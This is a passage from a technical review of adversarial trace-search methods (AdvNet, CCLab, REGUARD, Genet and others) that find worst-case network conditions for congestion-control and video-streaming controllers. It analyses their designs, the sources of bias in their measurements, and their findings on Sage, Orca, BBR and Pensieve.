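|R(e) − R(e′)| ≤ L × d(e, e′)

for any two traces *e* and *e′* in the feasible set, where *d* measures how far apart they are. If every trace lies within a distance *h* of some grid trace, the worst gap is then at most the largest gap on the grid plus L × h. With two bandwidths covering the range from 1 to 100 Mbps, some links will be about 25 Mbps from the nearest grid value however the tester places the two. Even a modest L would then add so much that the bound would be of little use.

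For many controllers no such constant exists, because a tiny change in the trace can flip a decision. Spiteri and colleagues give a worked example in which BOLA chooses the bitrate from the buffer level alone. Their formula puts the switch from 2.96 to 6 Mbps at a buffer of about 18.15 seconds. Two traces that differ very slightly could leave 18.1 seconds in the buffer on one and 18.2 on the other. If the link then falls to 0.5 Mbps, the smaller chunk arrives in 17.8 seconds and playback continues. The larger one takes 36 seconds and playback stalls for nearly 18. (A later version of BOLA can abandon a slow download, which softens this.)

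Pensieve behaves more smoothly on average, because its bitrate probabilities shift continuously with its inputs. But they can still shift steeply, and the effects build up over 48 chunks. A tester would need a proven limit on the total change. Formal verification can prove limits over a range of inputs, but it needs more computation as the number of steps grows.

Transport protocols have thresholds of their own. In Linux, a sender that gets no acknowledgement waits at least about 200 milliseconds before it assumes a loss and cuts its rate. Ahmed and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested DChannel, which splits one connection between a high-bandwidth path and a low-latency path. DChannel sends small control packets over the fast path first, so the sender expects short round trips and sets a short timeout. The data packets then take the slower path, with a one-way delay of 120 milliseconds,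 and the timer expires even though nothing is lost. DChannel did worse than the high-bandwidth path alone in this test, but it did better when they lowered that path's round-trip time below 200 milliseconds. They don't report how abruptly the result changes near the limit, but the mechanism suggests a sharp switch. A grid with delays of 50 and 150 milliseconds would have a point on each side of the switch but wouldn't show where it happens.

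Packet order can matter in the same way. A sender resends a packet after three duplicate acknowledgements, so one more packet overtaking a delayed one can change the rest of the connection.

### Random sampling

Random sampling can bound the probability of failure, but a worst-case test needs a different guarantee. The tester first defines failure, for instance as a gap above some value, and then draws *n* traces independently from a chosen distribution. If a trace from that distribution causes a failure with probability *p*, all *n* runs pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. If no run fails, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most about 3/n.

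After a thousand runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million such runs, or about 22 days on the server above. If the tester draws uniformly from the 6.6 × 10³⁹ ten-interval traces, a failure rate of one in a million still means that the controller fails on 6.6 × 10³³ of them.

The guarantee also depends on the distribution, and a simple one can make ordinary conditions very rare. For example, a streaming controller might fail whenever eight chunks in a row download at speeds in the lowest tenth of the allowed range. If the sampler picks each chunk's bandwidth independently and uniformly, the probability that a 48-chunk trace contains such a run is at most 4 in 10 million. Ten thousand random traces would have about a 0.4% chance of including even one. On a real network, half a minute of poor bandwidth is ordinary, because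 a slow connection tends to stay slow. Random traces have exposed large gaps in some experiments, but finding no failures with them is little evidence that a controller can handle sustained shortages.

Drawing traces from recordings of real connections makes the 3/n limit more useful, because an operator can then say how often the controller is likely to fail on the operator's network, provided the recordings represent that network well. The limit still covers only how common failures are, not how severe they are. With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of the distribution has a gap larger than the largest one in the sample, but the gaps on those traces could be slightly larger or, since Pensieve's score has no lower limit, thousands of times larger.

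An adversary that uses earlier results to choose its next traces can find rare failures sooner, but it still tries only a tiny part of the feasible set. Chen and colleagues found that a trace generated against one controller sometimes lowered a second controller's utilisation more than the trace generated against the second controller did, so the search against the second controller had missed a worse trace.

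## How adversarial search generates traces

Every adversarial search repeats the same loop. The adversary proposes a trace within the tester's limits. The controller runs on it, and so does the reference, unless the reference is a calculation such as link capacity. A scoring program computes the gap between the two results, and the adversary uses the gap to change how it proposes traces. The loop stops after a fixed time or a fixed number of traces, because the tester can't tell from the scores whether a worse trace remains.

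### Whole traces and single steps

AdvNet's adversary generates a complete trace before any program runs on it. Ahmed and colleagues represent the trace as T = (B, L, D, I), where B, L and D list the bandwidth, latency and duration of each interval and I holds the values that stay constant, such as the buffer size. A trace of ten intervals takes 31 numbers, which the adversary submits together to get a single score.

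Other adversaries choose the conditions while the controller is running. After each interval, the adversary observes the state of the network, such as throughput and queueing delay, and sets the link conditions for the next interval. If a congestion controller has just cut its window, the adversary can raise the capacity at once and leave much of the link idle. An adversary that generates the whole trace in advance has to find out by trial and error when the cut usually happens, and its trace raises the capacity at the wrong time whenever the cut comes earlier or later.

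Whole traces are simpler to work with. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the adversary can change one part of a trace and see how the final score changes. The controller and the reference can run separately on the finished trace, so a tester can add a new protocol without connecting the adversary to its live state. The drawback is that, for long, detailed traces, the adversary has to choose very many numbers based on a single score.

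Reinforcement learning suits the step-by-step approach. The adversary's policy maps the observed network state to the next link conditions, much as a controller's policy maps its observations to a sending rate. The tester freezes the controller's weights and trains only the adversary.

### From bandwidth generators to failure predictors

Gilad, Jay and colleagues trained their adversary by reinforcement learning in 2019, against simulated streaming and congestion controllers. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Genet*, describe its goal as a gap to the optimum with a penalty for bandwidth that isn't smooth:

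adversary's reward = optimal score − controller's score − p × roughness.

The weight p sets how much the penalty matters. The penalty discourages abrupt jumps, but a jump is still worthwhile if it widens the gap by more than the penalty. CCLab's later smoothness budget rules out such jumps no matter how much they would widen the gap. Gilad and colleagues took the optimum from a model, so they didn't need to run a second program alongside the controller.

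Outside networking, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues used regret in 2020 to generate training environments in a system called PAIRED. Because the best achievable score is unknown in most tasks, PAIRED trains two agents with identical architectures, as Xia and colleagues describe it, while a third network generates environments that maximise the difference between their rewards. An impossible environment gives both agents the same low reward, so the generator earns no reward for it. REGUARD applied the same idea six years later, replacing one agent with a frozen controller and the other with hand-written controllers or a planner.

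CC-Fuzz, which Devdeep Ray and Srinivasan Seshan published in 2022, searches with a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate traces, scores them, and builds the next generation by combining and randomly altering those that scored well. CC-Fuzz tests congestion controllers in the network simulator ns-3 and describes a link by its packet delivery times, the moments when it can send one packet from the queue. On a steady 12 Mbps link, these times are one millisecond apart. Deleting 50 in a row creates an outage of about 50 milliseconds, and moving them closer together creates a burst of capacity. CC-Fuzz can also generate competing traffic instead of changing the link.

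Genet, from the same year, looks for conditions where a rule-based controller beats a learned one. It searches over settings, each of which defines a whole family of traces. A setting fixes five or six ranges, for example a bandwidth of 2 to 3 Mbps that changes every 0 to 20 seconds and a playback buffer of 5 to 10 seconds. A generator then draws random traces within those ranges. For a setting *p*, Xia and colleagues define

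Gap(p) = R(rule-based controller, p) − R(learned controller, p),

where R is the average reward over ten traces drawn from *p*.

Genet maximises this gap by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for cases where each test takes a lot of time or computation. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts the gap for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The search then tests a setting where the predicted gap or the uncertainty is high. Within 15 steps, it found settings with gaps almost as large as the largest among 100 random settings. At ten traces per setting, that means 150 traces instead of 1,000.

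Genet uses these settings for training, which benefits more from a region where the learned controller usually loses than from a single bad trace. Averaging is a weakness in worst-case testing because a setting with a modest average gap may still contain a disastrous trace.

The choice of baseline also limits what Genet can find. When Xia and colleagues used Cubic, the learned controller rarely did worse than Cubic on links with random loss, because Cubic handles those links badly too. The search was therefore unlikely to propose them. Xia and colleagues suggested measuring the largest gap between the learned controller and any of several baselines, which REGUARD later did.

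Indago, a general method for testing reinforcement-learning agents that Biagiola and Tonella published in 2024, reduces the number of slow runs by predicting their outcomes. According to Hè and colleagues, who use it as a comparison, it trains a surrogate model to predict whether a scenario will cause a failure. The search then uses the model's gradients to find the small changes to a scenario that most increase the predicted chance of failure. Evaluating such a model takes far less time than running a controller in an emulator. But the model is trained on past runs, so it may be least accurate in the rare conditions where the worst failures occur. Hè and colleagues raise a similar objection to approximating a controller with a simpler model.

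### AdvNet and CCLab

AdvNet returned to genetic search but applied it to real protocol code. Its adversary combines traces by two-point crossover, which picks two positions at random and swaps the values between them. For example, swapping the middle two values of the bandwidth traces (50, 80, 20, 60) and (10, 95, 90, 30) gives (50, 95, 90, 60) and (10, 80, 20, 30). If a failure depends on two consecutive intervals, crossover can carry that pair intact into another trace. Mutation then gives each number a fixed chance of being replaced by a random whole number within the allowed range. Both operations produce only whole numbers, which the emulator requires.

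Ahmed and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation and a simpler method, epsilon-greedy search, which keeps the ten best traces found so far. It usually mutates one of them, but occasionally it draws a new trace at random.

In CCLab, Chen and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a separate adversary against each controller while it runs. At regular intervals, the adversary observes the network and sets the next bandwidth within the range and the smoothness budget. After training, they run the adversary several times and keep the trace on which the controller did worst, provided the trace meets their condition on queueing delay. They chose reinforcement learning because congestion control is already a loop of observations and actions that an adversary can join. It also let them write their goals and limits directly into the reward and the permitted actions.

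CCLab runs no other controller during its search, which makes the system simpler to build. Chen and colleagues compare the tested controller with others only after the search, so the comparison can't guide the adversary.

### REGUARD's two-level search

REGUARD puts that comparison inside the search. Hè and colleagues write the problem at two levels:

maximise over e ∈ E: J(π*ₑ; e) − J(π; e),

subject to π*ₑ ∈ argmax over π′ ∈ Π of J(π′; e).

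E is the feasible set, and the other symbols mean the same as in the definition of the gap. The outer level searches for the trace with the largest gap, and the inner level finds the best reference policy for each candidate trace.

The table shows invented scores for Sage and its three references on three traces.

| Trace | Sage | BBR | Cubic | NewReno | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity drops, then recovers | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
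| Random packet loss | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Nearly dead link | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Sage scores lowest on the nearly dead link, but the outer level ranks the trace where capacity drops and recovers higher. The inner level matters most on the trace with random loss. If Sage were compared only with Cubic, the gap on that trace would be −0.02, and the search would have moved away from a real weakness.

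Since both levels maximise the same difference, their order doesn't affect the answer:

maxₑ max over π′ of [J(π′; e) − J(π; e)] = max over π′ of maxₑ [J(π′; e) − J(π; e)].

A tester could search separately against BBR, Cubic and NewReno and keep the largest of the three gaps. If every search were perfect, this would give the same result as REGUARD's combined search. AdvNet takes a similar approach by searching separately for each pair of protocols, although its score is a relative gap. The combined search needs four runs per trace, one for Sage and one for each reference. Three separate searches of the same length need six runs in total for every four in the combined search, because each must run both Sage and its reference. In the combined search, the strongest reference can also change as the adversary moves to different kinds of traces.

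The outer level is a reinforcement-learning program that builds each trace one step at a time. At each step, it observes the state that the controller has produced in the network and chooses the next conditions, uₜ. REGUARD applies these conditions to the controller and the references, and the resulting gap is the program's reward. Over many traces, the program becomes more likely to choose conditions that led to large gaps. After training, its policy can generate more traces, and Hè and colleagues collect a varied set instead of relying on a single worst case.

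For Sage, the learner usually controls only bandwidth, on a logarithmic scale. If the range were 1 to 100 Mbps, the midpoint would be 10 Mbps, compared with about 50 on a linear scale. Hè and colleagues chose this scale because transport protocols respond to ratios, so a change from 1 to 2 Mbps matters about as much as one from 50 to 100. In other configurations, the learner also sets delay and loss. It can place losses in short bursts within a step, which an average loss rate would not show.

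For Pensieve, the learner sets the bandwidth chunk by chunk, and the short-window planner supplies the reference. The learner gets frequent feedback during the session, which makes it easier to tell which bandwidth change caused the loss. AdvNet's adversary receives only a score for the complete trace.

### Keeping parallel runs in step

Ahmed and colleagues considered reinforcement learning for AdvNet and rejected it. To compute a gap at each step, the adversary would have needed the controller and the reference to run simultaneously and go through each link change together. They found this hard to arrange reliably because small timing differences and process-scheduling delays often let the two runs drift apart. The adversary then acted on old or mismatched readings, so it was unclear which action had affected which conditions, and its training became unstable. They thought the problem could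 probably be solved, but that solving it would make the tool more complicated and less flexible.

Hè and colleagues had to solve this problem for four programs at once, Sage, BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Mahimahi normally replays a finished trace, so they modified it to let a control program change bandwidth, delay and loss during a run. Each of the four programs has a separate emulator with its own network ports and measurement channels.

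The control program labels each change of network conditions with a step number and the time at which all four emulators must apply it. Each emulator reports on its queue and the packets leaving it, which shows whether it used old settings or applied a change late. REGUARD doesn't score a step with either error, so the learner never receives a reward based on the mismatched readings that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

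At any moment, Sage and BBR share only the link conditions. BBR may have a full queue when Sage's is empty, and the search depends on such differences. The adversary also reacts to Sage's state, so it can change the link when Sage is vulnerable, whatever state BBR is in. The resulting performance gap is real for that trace, but it doesn't show that BBR is more robust than Sage. A search that timed its changes against BBR, with Sage as the reference, might find a large gap in Sage's favor.

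Synchronisation is much easier in a simulator, where the program controls when time advances. REGUARD also tests Park, a learned load balancer that assigns jobs to servers. For this test, it copies the simulator's complete state and runs each reference forward from its own copy, with the same arriving jobs.

REGUARD shows that a step-by-step search against several real protocols is possible with a custom emulator. Hè and colleagues did not compare it with AdvNet in their experiments, so it is unknown whether REGUARD finds larger gaps than AdvNet's simpler approach.

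### AdvNet's design tests

Ahmed and colleagues tested how much the description of a trace matters. They ran the same genetic algorithm on traces described as intervals of bandwidth and latency, as in AdvNet, and on traces described as packet delivery times, as in CC-Fuzz. Both runs used the same parameter limits and took about an hour. The table gives the largest relative gap between available and achieved throughput. Reno is an older loss-based controller from which NewReno derives.

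| Controller | AdvNet's intervals | CC-Fuzz's delivery times | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBR | 79.11% | 14.31% | 64.80 |
| Vegas | 84.71% | 27.29% | 57.42 |
| Cubic | 46.24% | 29.78% | 16.46 |
| Reno | 41.26% | 28.8% | 12.46 |

BBR used only about a fifth of the available capacity on AdvNet's trace, compared with about 86% on the trace built from delivery times. Ahmed and colleagues report an overall advantage of about 43% for AdvNet, although the four differences in the table average 38 percentage points.

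One of their two explanations is the size of the search space. A steady 12 Mbps link has 1,000 delivery times per second, so describing ten seconds packet by packet takes 10,000 numbers, while AdvNet uses 31 for ten intervals. Ahmed and colleagues used only 25 to 100 delivery times, but the best gap for BBR still fell from 14.31% with 25 to 5.91% with 100. The genetic algorithm made less progress in the same time when it had more numbers to choose.

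The other explanation is that AdvNet's adversary sets latency directly, while delivery times capture only some of latency's effects. This probably accounts for much of the difference for BBR, because one of the failures AdvNet found in BBR depended on a sudden fall in latency. Running AdvNet with latency held constant would have separated the benefit of a compact description from the benefit of controlling latency.

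The results are also weak evidence of how well CC-Fuzz itself would have done. Its code was unavailable, so Ahmed and colleagues reimplemented its trace description inside AdvNet, but not its genetic algorithm, which evolves several populations side by side, or its generation of competing traffic.

They also compared genetic search with random generation, using every ordered pair of five controllers and three weightings of throughput and delay. In one-hour runs, genetic search found gaps 23% larger on average. This is a useful gain, but random generation still did fairly well. A search that can test only hundreds of traces has few generations in which to improve them.

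With two hours per search, the genetic algorithm, Bayesian optimisation and epsilon-greedy search did about equally well. Ahmed and colleagues kept the genetic algorithm because its average was slightly higher. So in their experiments, using earlier scores in the search mattered more than the choice among these three methods.

### Why the highest score is too high

Emulated scores vary from run to run, and picking the highest score from hundreds of traces turns this random noise into a bias.

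Suppose a search tests 300 traces once each. The true average gap is 0.40 on 299 of them and 0.45 on the other, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured gap will average about 0.54, well above the true gap on any trace. The worst trace will produce that measurement only about 4% of the time, because any of the other 299 may measure higher by chance. The search therefore overstates the gap and usually returns the wrong trace.

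The first version of AdvNet returned the trace with the highest score observed during the search. When Ahmed and colleagues reran that trace, its average score was significantly lower.

AdvNet now spends the last 10% of its time re-evaluating the 25 highest-scoring traces. It runs each trace again, discards the half with the lowest average scores, and repeats this until no more than five remain. It then keeps testing those until the time runs out. Getting from 25 traces to three or four takes only about 45 evaluations, so most of this final period goes to the strongest candidates. If a trace scored high by chance, repeated runs tend to lower its average, and it is discarded.

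This step raised the final gap by 26% on average, about as much as genetic search gained over random generation in the other test. Spending more than 10% of the time on it gave worse results because it left less time for finding new traces.

To choose the elimination scheme, Ahmed and colleagues simulated the selection problem 2,000 times. Each trial had 50 random variables with true averages between 0 and 100, and the task was to find the one with the highest average from a limited number of noisy samples. Repeated elimination did better than dividing the samples equally, and better than an established method that gives more samples to candidates with variable scores or with averages close to the leader's. The established method did badly when few samples were allowed, because it needs at least two samples of each candidate to estimate the variation.

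Repeating every run during the search also reduces noise, but emulators that share a server interfere with each other. Ahmed and colleagues measured lower throughput with just two simultaneous runs, even on separate processor cores. Scoring each trace by the median of five simultaneous runs gave the best results for a given amount of time, but these were only slightly better than the results from a single run because the interference offset much of the benefit.

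Elimination makes the choice of trace more reliable, but the chosen trace's average can still be slightly too high because the same runs were used to choose it. Measuring that trace again with new runs removes this bias. Ahmed and colleagues do these runs one at a time so that interference doesn't affect the reported gap.

Choosing the best of several references creates a similar bias by inflating the reference score. If BBR, Cubic and NewReno all have a true score of 0.70 on a trace and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of the three scores averages about 0.717. This makes the measured gap about 0.017 too large on average. Averaging more runs of each reference before picking the best one reduces the error.

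An adversary that works step by step can also exploit randomness in the controller's decisions. Pensieve draws each bitrate from a probability distribution, so it occasionally picks a large chunk that runs its buffer down. An adversary that sees the low buffer can cut the bandwidth at that moment. When the tester replays the recorded trace, Pensieve may pick a smaller chunk and still have video in reserve when the bandwidth drops, so the gap will often be smaller than in the original run. For their congestion controllers, Chen and colleagues guard against this kind of luck by running each controller three times on the same selected trace and reporting the average.

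## What the searches have found

Searches have found large performance gaps in both learned and hand-written controllers. The sizes of these gaps are hard to compare because each study chose its own controllers, network conditions and reference. In REGUARD's congestion-control results, one learned controller looks fragile, but in CCLab's, two others look more robust than the hand-written controllers. In video streaming, the largest reported gap occurs on links that carry almost no data.

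### Sage after a drop in bandwidth

On the traces that REGUARD found, Sage scored on average 63.84% below the best of three hand-written programs, BBR, Cubic and NewReno. On the worst of those traces it scored 70.21% below. Hè and colleagues also ran Sage on random traces from the whole range of conditions, where the average gap was 40.66%, and on ordinary internet and mobile paths, where it was 1.66%.

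The larger gaps are close to the largest the score allows. A sender that fills the link without queueing or loss gets the maximum score of 0.85. One that sends almost nothing still gets 0.25, because its few packets never wait in a queue. If the reference reaches the maximum, a nearly idle sender scores 71% below it, about the same as Sage's gap on the worst trace. At the average gap of 64%, Sage would be using about a tenth of the link if it caused no queueing or loss.

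In one 50-second trace, the link's capacity fell from 150 to 5 Mbps at 12.6 seconds, and Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11. Sage took 2.45 seconds to get back to 50 packets, 6.3 seconds to reach 100 and 9.15 seconds to regain half its earlier window. BBR also cut its window at the drop, but regained half of it in 50 milliseconds. Over the whole trace, BBR's window averaged 1,066 packets and Sage's averaged 139.

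These figures are window sizes, not throughput, and a small window is right for a slow link. A 5 Mbps link carries about 417 packets a second. In the first second after the drop, Sage's window averaged 19 packets, enough to keep the link busy if the RTT is 46 milliseconds or less, while BBR's averaged 1,097. If BBR filled that window and the buffer had room, the last packet waited more than two and a half seconds. Sage may well have outscored BBR while the capacity was low.

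Sage's slow recovery when the capacity returned is better evidence of a fault. After the longest spell at 5 Mbps, BBR's window passed 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds of the link going back to 150 Mbps, while Sage's took 1.85 seconds to pass 100. On a path with an RTT of 40 milliseconds, a window of 100 packets delivers 30 Mbps, a fifth of what the link could carry. Hè and colleagues found many similar states where losses had stopped and delay was moderate, but Sage's delivery rate was still near the bottom of its usual range.

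Packet loss causes a similar overreaction. On a fast link with intermittent losses, Sage's throughput was 94% below BBR's, which stayed close to capacity. This is the kind of link BBR handles best, because it doesn't cut its rate at each loss. Cubic and NewReno do, so the gap on this trace would probably have been much smaller if BBR hadn't been one of the references. Hè and colleagues don't report how much of the average gap depends on BBR.

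Each controller ran alone on its link, and the score leaves out fairness to other connections. In that setup, a sender risks little by not slowing down after losses. On a shared link, the losses may come from a queue that other connections also use, and a sender that doesn't slow down can take their bandwidth. Sage's slow recovery is a weakness either way, but an operator of shared links would need a separate test before treating BBR's behaviour as the standard.

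### Orca and Canopy under changing bandwidth

Chen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about learned controllers. They trained one CCLab adversary against each of six controllers, then ran all six controllers on the worst trace from each adversary. The table gives their results in percentage points of link capacity. The last column uses the same data to compare each controller with whichever of the other five did best on the same trace, which is closer to REGUARD's measure.

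| Controller | Average use of capacity on random traces | Loss on the trace made against it | Largest loss on any of the six traces | Largest gap to the best other controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 10.1 | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 16.7 | 16.7 | 42.5 |
| TCP Illinois | 98.7% | 15.1 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 7.7 | 18.8 | 15.2 |
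| TCP LP | 85.6% | 10.2 | 29.6 | 34.2 |

Chen and colleagues base their conclusion on the largest losses, which were 7 and 12 points for the learned controllers and 17 to 30 for the hand-written ones. But when each controller faces only the trace made against it, Cubic loses less than Orca. Canopy and Orca still do best when each controller is measured against the best other controller, but Orca leads TCP Illinois by only 0.2 points. Vegas looks much worse on this measure because it normally uses only 65% of the link, so a modest fall from its own average leaves it far behind the others.

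The learned controllers also kept longer queues. Canopy had the highest queueing delay on all six adversarial traces, and Orca the second highest on five of them. On the trace made against Cubic, Canopy's queueing delay was 79 milliseconds and Orca's 72, compared with 44 for Cubic. The learned controllers may therefore gain part of their advantage in utilisation by accepting more delay. CCLab's floor on delay doesn't correct for this, because each controller has its own floor.

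Chen and colleagues examined why the learned controllers lost less. They first considered whether these controllers adjust their windows more smoothly, but found that they adjust them less smoothly. On the trace made against Canopy, the average change in window size was 6,545 for Orca and 7,149 for Canopy, compared with 158 to 951 for the hand-written controllers. Plots of the same trace show that Orca's window rises and falls with the available bandwidth, while Cubic's follows it only loosely. Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers do better because they respond faster. This is plausible, but plots from one trace don't establish the cause.

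TCP LP can waste capacity by responding slowly to changes in bandwidth. In one trace, the adversary repeatedly raised the bandwidth to a peak and then let it decline. LP increased its window linearly and didn't fully follow each decline, so some packets stayed in the queue from one cycle to the next. After several cycles, LP's smoothed delay measurement crossed its congestion threshold, and LP cut its window sharply even though the link hadn't dropped a packet. It then resumed its slow increase and missed much of the next peak. LP used 75% of the capacity on this trace, while Orca used 93%. LP is designed to cut its window early to give way to other traffic, but there was no other traffic here.

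In a separate test, Chen and colleagues kept the network unchanged and shifted the minimum RTT that the controller observed. With shifts of up to 50%, Canopy lost 2.6 points of utilisation, Orca 7.7, Vegas 10.6 and BBR 14.7. With shifts of up to 5%, only BBR lost more than a point. On recordings of real mobile networks, Vegas lost 11.5 points and BBR 7.0 under the 50% shifts, again more than Orca or Canopy. The test is harsh on BBR because it relies directly on the minimum RTT, and the result doesn't apply to faults in other measurements.

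### Why REGUARD and CCLab can both be right

The two studies tested different learned controllers. Orca and Canopy only rescale the window that Cubic proposes, while Sage runs without an underlying algorithm like Cubic. Cubic might limit the damage when Orca's neural network makes a mistake, but neither study tested this.

The network conditions also differed. CCLab varied only bandwidth, so its links lost packets only when a buffer overflowed, whereas REGUARD could also add losses unrelated to congestion. REGUARD's drop from 150 to 5 Mbps also started above CCLab's 96 Mbps limit. Both of the Sage failures described above therefore happened under conditions that CCLab's adversary couldn't create.

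The two methods would measure different things even on identical traces. Chen and colleagues measure how far a controller falls below its own average on random traces, while Hè and colleagues measure how far it falls below the best alternative on the same trace. A consistently mediocre controller therefore does well on CCLab's measure but badly on REGUARD's. BBR performed better in both of the Sage examples, but Chen and colleagues didn't include it in their bandwidth tests, so their results don't show whether it would have beaten Orca and Canopy there.

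Hè and colleagues never searched for traces that hurt BBR, Cubic or NewReno, so REGUARD's figure for Sage doesn't show that learned controllers do worse in their worst cases than hand-written ones. To compare the two kinds, researchers would need to search against each controller under the same limits and with the same set of references.

### Failures in the Linux kernel

Ahmed and colleagues used AdvNet to search for weaknesses in hand-written controllers. They tested all 17 congestion controllers in the Linux kernel, using each of the other 16 in turn as the reference. They ran each pairing twice, scoring throughput alone and then throughput and delay weighted equally, for a total of 544 searches. AdvNet found an adversarial trace in 448 (82%) of the searches, and each of the 17 controllers fell well behind at least one other.

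With throughput alone as the score, BBR's relative gap was above 0.8 against all 16 references, which means it achieved less than a fifth of their throughput. A kernel bug caused this. AdvNet's traces kept the delay high for about a second and then lowered it abruptly, so newer packets overtook older ones. The receiver sent duplicate acknowledgements, which the sender treated as a sign of loss, so it resent a packet that was only late. When the copy arrived after the original, the receiver failed to update its acknowledgement number and kept requesting a packet it already had. BBR eventually hit its retransmission timeout and stopped sending for a while.

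BBR triggered the bug because it spaces its packets out steadily instead of sending them in bursts, but the bug wasn't in BBR's algorithm. AdvNet couldn't reproduce the failure in a later kernel from BBR's developers, but it found other traces on which BBR v1 and v3 performed much worse in that kernel than Cubic and Vegas. On one of them, Cubic sped up quickly while BBR v3 stayed slow for the whole test. When Ahmed and colleagues extended the run, v3 gradually sped up, so a short test would exaggerate how much speed a long download loses.

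An upgrade can also make a controller worse on some networks. AdvNet found traces on which BBR v1 achieved more than five times the throughput of v3. On one trace where BBR v1 and Cubic shared a link, Cubic got 12 times the throughput of BBR v1, but when Ahmed and colleagues replaced v1 with v3, v3 got 11.6 times the throughput of Cubic. In another link-sharing test, on the older kernel, one of the two connections ran normally for 40 to 80 seconds, then dropped to sending one packet at a time and never recovered. BBR's developers acknowledged the problem.

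AdvNet found traces where adding a second path reduced performance for all four of the kernel's multipath controllers, which manage connections that use several paths at once. In one case, Balia achieved 85.5% less throughput with two links than with one. The receiver had delayed an acknowledgement by about 40 milliseconds, and Balia responded by slowing down on both links, although one still had plenty of bandwidth.

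These tests found serious failures in hand-written controllers even after decades of use, but none included a learned controller, so they don't show whether learned or hand-written controllers are more robust. The rankings also vary widely between tests. TCP LP had one of the lowest average gaps in AdvNet's throughput tests, but in CCLab it lost more utilisation than any other controller. AdvNet varied delay and buffer size as well as bandwidth, which may explain part of the difference.

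### Pensieve on nearly dead links

Hè and colleagues report Pensieve's gaps on a logarithmic scale because the gaps vary widely in size. Their ratios show that the logarithm is base 10, so the figures can be converted back into QoE points. Each second of stalling lowers QoE by 4.3 points, so the gaps can also be expressed as stall time. The converted figures are typical values rather than ordinary averages, because Hè and colleagues took logarithms before averaging.

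| Source of the traces | Mean log gap | Gap in points | Equivalent stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGUARD | 4.84 | about 69,000 | 4.5 hours |
| Random | 4.00 | 10,000 | 39 minutes |
| Indago | 1.29 | 19 | 4.5 seconds |
| Genet | 1.21 | 16 | 3.8 seconds |
| Gilad and colleagues' method | 1.19 | 15 | 3.6 seconds |
| Ordinary recordings | 1.09 | 12 | 2.9 seconds |

A perfect session of 48 chunks at the top bitrate earns only 206 points, so nearly all of a 69,000-point gap has to come from stalls. A single decision can produce a gap that large. At 0.001 Mbps, a chunk encoded at 4,300 kbps takes 17,200 seconds to arrive, while one encoded at 300 kbps takes 1,200. The extra 16,000 seconds of stalling lower the score by 68,800 points. The base-10 logarithm of 68,800 is 4.84, the same as REGUARD's average.

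Hè and colleagues found that this choice was part of a wider pattern. In one set of 6,248 decisions, 78.6% fell in periods of scarce bandwidth. In those periods, Pensieve requested an average of 423 kbps, compared with 301 kbps for the planner with knowledge of the future. Pensieve requested 1,200 kbps or more in 10.4% of these decisions, compared with 0.04% for the planner.

The planner averaged 301 kbps in these periods, just above the lowest available bitrate of 300 kbps. It hardly needed its knowledge of the future, since a rule that always requested 300 kbps would have made almost the same choices. The overshooting was therefore avoidable once the shortage was visible. The exception is the first chunk of a shortage, which can account for most of the gap on a link with almost no bandwidth.

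Pensieve's random choice of bitrate lowers its score further on such links. Suppose it requests 300 kbps, the correct choice, 99% of the time and 4,300 kbps the other 1%. On a 3 Mbps link with a reasonable buffer, the occasional large chunk does little harm. At 0.001 Mbps, the large chunks reduce the score by 688 points per chunk when averaged over all chunks, or about 33,000 over a full session. A controller could therefore be right almost all the time and still show a gap nearly half as large as the one REGUARD found.

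### Whether such a link is realistic

A link of 0.001 Mbps delivers one full-sized packet every 12 seconds. Real connections sometimes fall this low, for example when a train enters a tunnel, but usually recover within seconds or minutes. In REGUARD's streaming traces, a dip lasts until the requested chunk arrives, so requesting a large chunk at the wrong moment prolongs the dip to almost five hours.

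Pensieve loses far fewer points for the same mistake if the outage ends on its own. Suppose the buffer is empty and the link runs at 0.001 Mbps for 10 seconds, then returns to 3 Mbps. The chunk at 4,300 kbps arrives after 15.7 seconds and the one at 300 kbps after 10.4. The extra 5.3 seconds lower the score by about 23 points instead of 68,800.

A higher minimum bandwidth would also rule out gaps of this size. At 0.2 Mbps, the minimum in Mao and colleagues' test recordings, a chunk at 4,300 kbps takes 86 seconds to download. Even if Pensieve requested the top bitrate for all 48 chunks, the stalls would subtract less than 18,000 points, about a quarter of REGUARD's typical gap. The figure of 4.84 is therefore evidence that Pensieve requests too high a bitrate when bandwidth is scarce, but its size mostly reflects how slow the tester let the link become and how long it stayed slow. No viewer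 would sit through a stall of several hours, but the score doesn't account for viewers giving up.

The range of bandwidths probably also explains why the older methods did so poorly. Hè and colleagues ran the adversary of Gilad and colleagues against Pensieve and got a gap only slightly larger than on ordinary recordings. *Automatic Curriculum Generation for Learning Adaptation in Networking* (2022), which introduced Genet, describes how this adversary works on streaming. Before each chunk, the adversary observes the last bitrate, the buffer, the possible sizes of the next chunk, the number of chunks left, and the last throughput and download time. It then sets the next bandwidth and loses one point of reward for each unit of change. If the unit is 1 Mbps, a fall from 3 to 0.001 Mbps subtracts only 3 points and can add tens of thousands. An adversary with access to such slow links should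 have learned to use them, so the version in this comparison either had a higher minimum bandwidth or trained badly.

### How well random traces did

After REGUARD's traces, random traces produced the largest gaps on both Sage and Pensieve. For Sage, the increase over the gap on ordinary paths was 63% as large with random traces as with REGUARD's. For Pensieve, random traces produced a gap about 800 times as large as the ordinary one, and REGUARD's search made it another seven times larger. Most of the damage therefore came from allowing harsher conditions, and the search increased it further. A tester who can't build a synchronised emulator could find serious problems in either controller by drawing random traces from the same range.

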